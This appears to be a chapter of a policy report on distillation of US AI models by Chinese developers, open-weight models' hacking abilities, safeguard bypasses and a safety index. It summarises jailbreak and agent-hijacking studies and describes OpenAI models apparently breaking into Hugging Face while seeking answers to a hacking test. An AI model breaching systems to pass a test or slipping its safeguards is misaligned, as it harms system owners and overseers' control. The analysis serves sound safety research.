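Without a teacher, a developer can improve a model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem many times and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. If the model solves a hard problem once in 200 attempts, the developer pays for the compute used in all 200 to get one good example. The teacher's developer has already paid for that search, so a distiller gets the worked solution for the price of a query. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to teams short of compute because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

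Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) measures how much compute distillation saves. It compares reinforcement learning with distillation from a stronger Qwen model, applying each to the same 8-billion-parameter model and testing the results on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest.

| Method | GPU hours | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 55.0% | 42.8% |
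| Reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6% | 55.5% |
| Distillation | 1,800 | 74.4% | 65.5% |

Distillation produced better scores with a tenth of the computing. That figure excludes the teacher's own training, which is fair here because a company distilling another developer's model doesn't have to train the teacher. But Alibaba owned the teacher and could use its full output probabilities, so a company that sees only Claude's text would probably save less computing.

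A student model learns only what the teacher's text contains, and only as much of that as it can absorb. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes training a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on worked solutions from American commercial models. Its score on school word problems rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, but only to 3% when it was trained on just questions and final answers. The low starting score suggests that it also had to learn how to present an answer. On a harder set of problems, it reached only 12 to 16% with worked solutions, compared with 11% with just questions and final answers.

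*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that beyond a certain point a better teacher produces a worse student, because the student can no longer imitate it. It also found that distillation beats ordinary pre-training only when a teacher already exists and the student's training compute stays below a threshold. With enough data and compute, ordinary training does at least as well. Distillation therefore helps most when compute is scarce, but a distiller still needs chips to pre-train its model and serve users.

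### The allegations and the replies

When DeepSeek released R1, White House AI adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. A year later, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had run a larger campaign from 22 April to 5 June, using almost 25,000 accounts, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

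| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, agents |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic identified the developers from internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data that outsiders cannot check. Anthropic also competes with these developers and supports export controls.

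On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming the four developers in the table plus StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, as CyberScoop reports. They accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), and said that Z.AI had collected billions of tokens of output from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus. The agencies were cautious about Beijing's role, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness" but did not allege that the government directed them.

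The agencies also objected that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost excludes the data it obtained through distillation. That data may have cost little, since a billion tokens costs $15,000 at an assumed price of $15 per million. The larger omission is what American developers spent to build the original model.

A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. AsiaOne reports that at private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

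Distillation is standard practice. Anthropic says frontier developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the Trump administration also treats small-scale or authorised distillation as normal, but objects to fake accounts and breaches of companies' terms. The dispute is therefore mostly about how the Chinese companies got their data. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that neither country's law clearly defines distillation, which is why American companies have lobbied instead of suing. Osmonbekov (2026) reported that export controls did not cover distillation as of June.

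### How much of China's progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by an AI researcher, argues that people have "oversold" distillation from frontier models and that losing it would not greatly hamper Chinese developers.

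If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens, which is only a guess, they totaled 144 billion tokens. That is 0.4% of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro, so distillation on this scale can't replace pre-training. But it is an enormous amount for post-training. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University further trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 10,750 examples, built from about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1.

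DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to less than a billion tokens, which seems too few for distillation to be the core of its strategy. But Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, and the agencies say that DeepSeek also targeted Gemini, GPT and Grok.

The delay of Z.AI's GLM-5.5 is better evidence that distillation matters, because American safeguards against distillation contributed to it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that permanently losing access to distillation would cause a temporary setback, and that independent developers would suffer more than large technology companies that have their own data. Z.AI fits that prediction so far, though one delayed model can't show whether the setback is temporary.

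### Do the safeguards carry over?

American developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. Distillation cannot copy the filters, because they are not part of the model. A student model could learn to refuse, but only if its training data includes refusals, and a company that wants coding examples has little reason to collect them. Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", but it cites no experiment.

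In an academic study, *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three larger models into smaller ones from the same families, using a standard set of harmless instructions. The smaller models had already learned to refuse harmful requests. The table gives the share of attacks in the HarmBench test that succeeded before and after distillation, depending on whether the training text included the special markers that chatbots use to separate speakers.

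| Student | Before | After, without markers | After, with markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

Training on harmless data was enough to weaken refusals, though how much they weakened depended heavily on formatting. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so at least part of the problem comes from further training of any kind.

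Training a student model on a teacher's refusals does not reliably make the student safer. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on o1-mini's replies to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, then tested them on 3,150 different prompts. Gemma's rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% and Qwen's from 5.7% to 8.3%, while Llama's small rise was not statistically significant. o1-mini's own rate was 3.1%. About a third of its replies were careful discussions of sensitive topics instead of plain refusals, and the students seem to have copied the discussion without the judgement behind it. When Zhang and colleagues removed these replies from the training data, two of the three models became safer than before distillation.

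Developers can also restore a model's safety after distillation. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compares six models distilled from R1 with the models they were built on. Accuracy at identifying risky content fell from 76.2% to 74.0% after distillation, then rose to 83.1% with extra safety training. But such training can make a model less capable. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), training on another model's safe answers made one model 25.3% safer but worsened its reasoning.

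Most of these experiments used small models, so they give little idea of how large the loss would be at the frontier. But they suggest that a follower gets the teacher's skills more easily than its safeguards, and that the result depends on whether the follower does its own safety training. Distillation can therefore bring a careless developer closer to the frontier without improving its safety practices.

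### Does distillation explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking?

Distillation may also fail to transfer some dangerous abilities. Kimi K3 comes close to the best American models on general benchmarks but scored 32.2% on a test of writing software exploits, where the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained it largely on Claude's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would include few examples of the skill. The British and American institutes that ran the test switched off the American models' filters, so it measured abilities that a developer using distillation could hardly have reached.

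*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that makes this plausible. The researchers trained a small model on English and Korean, suppressed its Korean, and then trained a new model from scratch on its outputs. The original model quickly recovered its Korean with a little retraining. The new model took much longer, in some cases nearly as long as a model that had never seen Korean. The original had kept the suppressed knowledge, but most of it had not passed to the new model.

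Kimi K3 is a much less clear case, because Moonshot also trained it on other data that could have taught it about hacking. The American institute's records show that Chinese models have consistently lagged on cyber tasks since early 2025, but a shortage of compute for reinforcement learning could equally explain this. A better test would compare Kimi K3's results on several subjects that Anthropic filters with its results on several equally hard subjects that Anthropic does not filter. If filtering explains the lag, filters on American models slow the spread of dangerous skills even to developers who ignore the terms of service.

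### Would followers distil without chip controls?

Distillation can cut the cost of a training stage by up to 90%, which appeals to any developer that is behind. Chip controls give Chinese developers a stronger reason to distil, but followers without chip restrictions do it too. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American developer that faces no export controls, used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin post-training its Inkling model. American developers could presumably distil Claude and GPT as well if the terms of service allowed it.

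The timing doesn't clearly suggest that the controls caused the distillation either. The controls began in October 2022, but the agencies date the large campaigns from late 2024, when reasoning models had just made American models' answers much more useful as training data. Interconnected attributes the distillation to a gap in the Chinese market, where few companies sell the specialised training data that American developers buy. More chips would not fill that gap, though they would let Chinese developers generate more data with their own models.

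Anthropic argues that export controls limit distillation because distilling at scale takes advanced chips, but the arithmetic only partly supports this. Training a model the size of V4-Pro on 144 billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^22 operations, which 1,000 H100s could finish in little more than a day, so chip controls can hardly prevent it. The controls matter more when a distiller uses Claude to write tasks for reinforcement learning, because the distiller's model then has to attempt those tasks many times.

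### Catching up without overtaking

A developer cannot distill a model until it has access to it, and then needs time to collect answers and train. If the leading developer keeps a model in-house for two months and copying takes four, the developer copying it is six months behind on whatever it copies, however many answers it buys. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Similarly, DeepSeek found in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that distillation was economical and effective for small models, but thought that further advances might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

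Student models sometimes outperform their teachers. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter model overtook its 8-billion-parameter teacher on a type of logic puzzle. A follower could also combine lessons from several leaders, or distil first and then improve its model through its own research. But that research takes compute, and in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI sees no reason to expect developers with little compute to innovate faster than those with plenty. Chip controls therefore hinder a developer trying to overtake the leaders more than one trying to follow them closely.

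A developer that only follows the leader closely may still reduce safety, because it shortens the time the leader and governments have to prepare. American developers can try to lengthen that time by detecting distillers or withholding their best models. The September advisory also suggests subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers without telling them, although The Next Web warns that innocent customers would sometimes get worse answers too. These measures don't stop anyone from distilling open-weight models, which Lambert observes in *How distillation is used today* are now good enough to reduce the need for Claude or GPT as teachers. A developer cut off from American models could still learn from Kimi or DeepSeek, but those models are themselves months behind.

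## Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and the safety of openly released models

Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so their safety depends on whoever downloads them as well as on the developer. In 2026, British and American government institutes tested several of these models, mainly for hacking ability. They found that the models were about as good at hacking as American models from four to seven months earlier and rarely refused a hacking task.

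Some critics of the chip controls add that Chinese companies publish their weights partly because they are short of chips. If that is right, the controls have a harmful behaviour effect, because they push developers toward releases that nobody can undo.

### How far open models trail in hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of the lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest required ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best American models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

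The institute also ran a longer test on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse. Together the two tests gave a lag of 4 to 7 months. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

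UK AISI put less weight on the network result because it has only a few such networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be a little shorter. But two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had just made some of the largest jumps the institute had seen, and it did not know how soon open models would follow.

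At first they did not. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and a week later the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for partial progress. The exact scores below come from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

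| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into the most serious kind of attack | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was therefore the best open model and still far behind, possibly because Moonshot had distilled it from models that filter out hacking.

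Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, a result the averages don't show. The two most reliable American models completed it six and seven times. Even one success is worrying, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one. If each attempt has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. That overstates the danger to a real company, because the simulated network had no defenders to notice failed attacks. The 10% figure is also a rough estimate, because it comes from only ten attempts.

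Open models soon improved. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it was close to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives their numbers. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. On a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while GLM-5.2 had failed them all.

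Testers with less of a stake also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute judged GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. It still trailed the leading closed models.

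UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, has the newest result. It compares Moonshot's latest open model with Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new networks with stronger defences. On one of them, Doing Life, which has real-time antivirus software on every machine, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model finished the institute's hardest network. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, puts the cost at about $42 per successful run.

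Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the model trailed Mythos 5 by four or five months. UK AISI concluded that the lag had stayed about the same, while the capabilities available to everyone had increased.

The formula used for DeepSeek suggests that strict enforcement of the November 2026 chip rule would add three months to the general lag. If it added as much to the hacking lag, that lag would be 7 to 10 months, roughly what it was in 2025, which would be a substantial gain for defenders.

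### What the models refuse

Tests of GLM-5.2's refusals seem to contradict each other. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get around its refusals.

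The two institutions probably measured different things. GLM-5.2 mostly refused the 30 requests that CAISI wrote with an openly malicious purpose. It refused none of the 10 ExploitBench tasks that CAISI gave it to carry out as an agent, which stated no bad intent. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to react to stated bad intentions more than to dangerous work. A competent attacker has no reason to state such an intention, and a request to exploit a known flaw can look the same whether it comes from a criminal or from a company testing its own software.

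Kimi K3.1 Pro shows the same pattern. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model helped with 0.3% of direct requests concerning chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% after a simple bypass. In UK AISI's simulated networks, it refused no tasks even without a bypass. Kimi K3 had not refused any either.

The American models ran without their outer safeguards in those network tests, so the fair comparison is with the publicly available versions. CAISI tested those versions separately on biology and found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results show how readily GLM-5.2 answers, not how useful its answers would be.

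GLM-5.2 did better at protecting its own user from "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it will obey them. None of the 31 public attacks CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. It also held out longer than other open models against attacks that CAISI developed specially, though not as long as closed American models. Customers notice when somebody hijacks their agent, which gives Z.ai a commercial reason to prevent it. They have much less reason to complain that the model is too willing to help with hacking, since the victims are other people.

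### Why nobody can recall a release

A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban accounts, filter dangerous exchanges, fix safeguards that fail and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for the copies people download. Z.ai can still filter what people do on its own service.

Openly released models include their refusal training, but users can remove it with further training. Vonk puts the cost of removing it from GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. As CAISI points out, tests that rely on prompting alone therefore show the least that a determined person could get from an open model. They are still useful for judging casual misuse, because many people who would type a harmful question would not retrain a model to get an answer.

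Open release also undermines the weighted average S used earlier, because S assumes that each developer controls its model. A company could test an open model thoroughly and earn a high score, but still be unable to control what the least careful users do with it.

Large models need a lot of memory, which limits who can run them. At one byte per parameter, the format in which CAISI ran GLM-5.2, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100s, and processing text would take more. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It would fit on about five H100s, which would cost $10 an hour to rent at the $2 per chip that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. The hardware requirement may keep amateurs from running Kimi K3, but it would hardly stop a criminal group from running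 GLM-5.3.

Using these models is cheap too. UK AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long run on one of its networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro was the weakest of them, but an attacker could run it 71 times for the price of one run with Opus.

Mistakes also last longer with an open model. If researchers discover six months after release that a closed model can do something dangerous, its developer can add a filter the same day. The developer of an open model can only publish a safer successor, which users don't have to adopt, while better tools and techniques can make every existing copy of the original more dangerous.

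### Hugging Face's defence, and the failures of closed models

Open weights have benefits that are hard to get from closed models. Users can keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research also requires access to weights, including some of UK AISI's work.

An attack on Hugging Face, which hosts most openly released models, gave defenders of open weights their best example. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's systems through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the security team tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines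 and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model privately also kept the stolen passwords and attack data inside the company, which a closed model with looser safeguards would not have done.

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, another DeepLearning.AI article, explains that OpenAI's closed models carried out the intrusion by accident while trying to find the answers to a hacking test. A Chinese company's open model helped to clean up the damage. The incident weakens any simple ranking that treats closed American models as safer, though it doesn't show that open weights are safe.

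Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster, since a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can. Both may be right about different victims. Hugging Face employs experts and owns powerful chips, so it could use GLM-5.2 to defend itself over a weekend, which most hospitals could not do.

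Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. Developers could keep the safeguards and give defenders special access. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models. But this lets two American companies decide who counts as a defender, and a victim who has not registered may be unable to get access during an attack.

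Closed models' safeguards also fail. FAR.AI, the research group that tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, found hundreds of ways, each effective on many kinds of request, to bypass the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Anthropic's own tests, Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that never worked on the protected versions of Claude. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a rival's, so the size of that difference deserves some suspicion. Every closed developer still has the advantage of being able to fix a weakness once somebody reports it.

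### Z.ai and Moonshot become more careful

Since the summer, Z.ai and Moonshot have become somewhat more careful about releasing models. If a shortage of compute made Chinese developers cut corners on safety, their releases should instead have become more careless as their models improved.

The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Z.ai let selected security companies test GLM-5.3 for two weeks before it published the weights under a permissive licence for anyone to download. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws. The testing period was a modest precaution, because two weeks gives defenders little time to fix the flaws the model finds.

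Moonshot's approach may last longer than refusal training, which users can easily undo. It removed material about hacking from the data and practice tasks used to train K3.1 Pro, while keeping general programming. To restore the missing knowledge, users have to find suitable data and train the model on it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, so it failed twice as often.

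Even after the filtering, K3.1 Pro was better at hacking than its predecessor, and good enough to match Mythos 5 a few weeks later. Hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which developers want to keep.

Moonshot said that it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This commitment is weaker than it sounds because closed American models lead, so an open model can be the most dangerous one ever published without extending that frontier. K3.1 Pro did this when it became the first open model to match Mythos 5 on UK AISI's networks.

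A similar problem affects any developer that judges its model against what people can already download. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of a new open model for its effect on biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It compares Beam with 12 other open models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and concludes that Beam's effect would be limited in all four areas. The comparison is reasonable for a single release, because a model no better than existing ones gives attackers little new. But each powerful release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of releases that each add little risk can together add a lot.

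Governments have done little to set a firmer limit. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing new models reportedly leaves out open ones. Graham Webster of Stanford notes that Chinese rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse. But in October, Beijing proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that find security flaws. If officials decided that publishing weights counts as exporting, these rules could limit open releases more than anything Washington has done.

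### Do chip shortages lead to open release?

Export controls may encourage developers to release their models openly. A developer with few chips can serve few customers, so it earns little by keeping a model to itself. If it publishes the weights, cloud companies with plenty of chips can run the model, and the developer gains users and influence without paying for the compute. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, for example, it used Nvidia chips that included the B200 and B300, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to Z.ai.

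Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) suggests another reason. Companies with few chips can save compute by sharing research, because each can build on the others' models instead of repeating their work. DeepSeek, for example, spent under $300,000 on the extra training that turned V3 into R1. Chinese developers do borrow from one another. GLM-5.2 uses a version of DeepSeek's method for reading long texts with less compute, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. But Z.ai could have learned that method from a technical paper, so sharing research is a better explanation for publishing methods than for releasing the weights of a company's best model.

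Z.ai's announcement *GLM-5.2 is Fully Open, Frontier Intelligence Belongs to Everyone* promised "radical openness" in answer to "external blockades and restrictions". But in that passage Z.ai complained about the sudden loss of access to leading AI models and did not mention chips. A company that wants developers to trust it also has an obvious reason to present a commercial decision as a principle.

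DeepSeek's prices don't fit the shortage argument well. A company that couldn't serve all its customers would normally charge more, but V4-Pro is very cheap, and DeepSeek had already set off a price war in 2024 by cutting its prices to a thirtieth of OpenAI's. Its prices are low partly because its models need little compute, and it may also be accepting losses to win users. Neither explanation suggests that DeepSeek publishes weights because it can't serve all its customers.

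Moonshot and Z.ai also sell access to the models whose weights they publish. Kimi K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, with memberships of up to $199 a month, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot published the weights under a restrictive licence. A company that mainly wanted others to serve its model would be more likely to choose a permissive licence, as Z.ai did for GLM-5.2, so the serving argument may describe Z.ai better than Moonshot.

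Timing weakens the argument further, because Z.ai's researchers were publishing model weights before the chip shortage. CAISI dates the company's first GLM models to March 2021, and by August 2022, two months before the chip controls, the researchers had published the weights of a model with 130 billion parameters.

Developers with plenty of chips also publish weights. Beam's comparison includes OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Nvidia, which supplies the chips, profits when people run models of any kind, so it has a good reason to give some away. Alibaba has a similar reason because it sells cloud computing. A permissive licence helped its Qwen models attract over 100,000 modified versions on Hugging Face by late 2025, and some of the people who build on Qwen will presumably rent Alibaba's servers.

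OpenAI, however, publishes a 120-billion-parameter model and keeps its best models private, while Moonshot and Z.ai publish their flagships. Compute may indirectly explain some of this difference. A company with the world's best model can charge for something nobody else has, but one that is five months behind has less to protect and needs attention more. Anything that keeps Chinese developers behind, including the controls, then gives them more reason to publish. But lower spending also holds them back, so they would probably still be behind, and have the same reasons to publish, even if they could buy any chips they wanted.

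Openness also attracts engineers and official approval. In the 2024 interview in which he complained about chips, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that open source was more a cultural matter than a commercial one and that it helped a company attract talented people. Xi Jinping has backed open weights. Two days after Kimi K3's launch, Beijing's city government celebrated it in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Openness doesn't seem to deter investors. Z.ai gives its best models away and had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but its market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July.

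Chip shortages are therefore probably a minor cause of open release, adding to other reasons Chinese developers had for it. If they were the main cause, the chip controls would do safety more harm than good. Suppose that without the controls Moonshot would trail by four months and keep its models closed, and that with them it trails by seven months but publishes the weights. The controls would delay its models by three months, but every safeguard that depends on controlling access would then be lost. If Moonshot would have published anyway, the three-month delay is a clear gain.

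The November 2026 rule could help test whether a lack of serving capacity drives open release. It threatens to cut Moonshot off from the foreign data centres it depends on, which would leave it with fewer chips to serve customers. If such shortages drive open release, Chinese companies should publish more of their best models in 2027, on more permissive terms and with fewer delays. Moonshot's filtering and Z.ai's two-week wait are evidence against this, but both came before the rule, when neither company had yet lost that compute.

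## The AI Safety Index and who holds the compute

Moving compute from Chinese to American developers makes the frontier safer only if the American developers are more careful. The earlier example defining S used invented scores of 2.5 and 1.0. The closest thing to real scores is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. In the latest edition, five American developers average 1.8 out of 4.3 and three Chinese developers average 0.7.

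xAI scored lowest of the American companies and below two of the three Chinese ones, yet its owner, SpaceX, has the largest AI data centre in the world. This complicates what otherwise looks like good news for supporters of the controls.

### How the panel grades

The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk assessment:** whether a company tests its best model for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders test it too.
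- **Current harms:** results on safety benchmarks, protection of safeguards and privacy, past incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks:** published rules for what the company will do as its models become more dangerous.
- **Existential safety:** plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- **Governance and accountability:** the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
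- **Information sharing:** what the company discloses, which voluntary schemes it joins and how it lobbies.

The institute's staff gathered public evidence until 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. The graders include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford; and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

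Each reviewer gave letter grades in the domains they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. Reviewers graded companies against fixed standards rather than against each other, so in principle every company could get an A.

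The table shows the July 2026 results alongside those of the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December.

| Company | Country | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | US | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | US | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
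| Z.ai | China | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | US | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | France | – | 0.33 | – |

Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+, and the three lowest-scoring companies failed. Because one of the three is American, one Chinese and one European, the institute concluded that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one". That fairly describes the bottom of the table, but the top three companies are all American in both editions, and no Chinese company has scored above 1.12 in either.

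Small score changes between the editions mean little, because two reviewers left the panel, one joined, and the institute added indicators for major incidents and military use. OpenAI, for example, dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03. The falls of more than half a point at xAI and DeepSeek are harder to explain by a change of reviewers. DeepSeek got worse grades in four of the six domains.

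The companies differ most visibly in how they test for dangerous abilities. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts test how much Claude Opus 4.7 could contribute to a known type of weapon. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's answers on laboratory problems with those of 12 people with doctorates. DeepSeek and Alibaba mentioned no tests of biological, chemical or hacking risk in their documentation for V4 and Qwen 3.5 Max. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, but presented the score as an achievement, not as part of a risk assessment.

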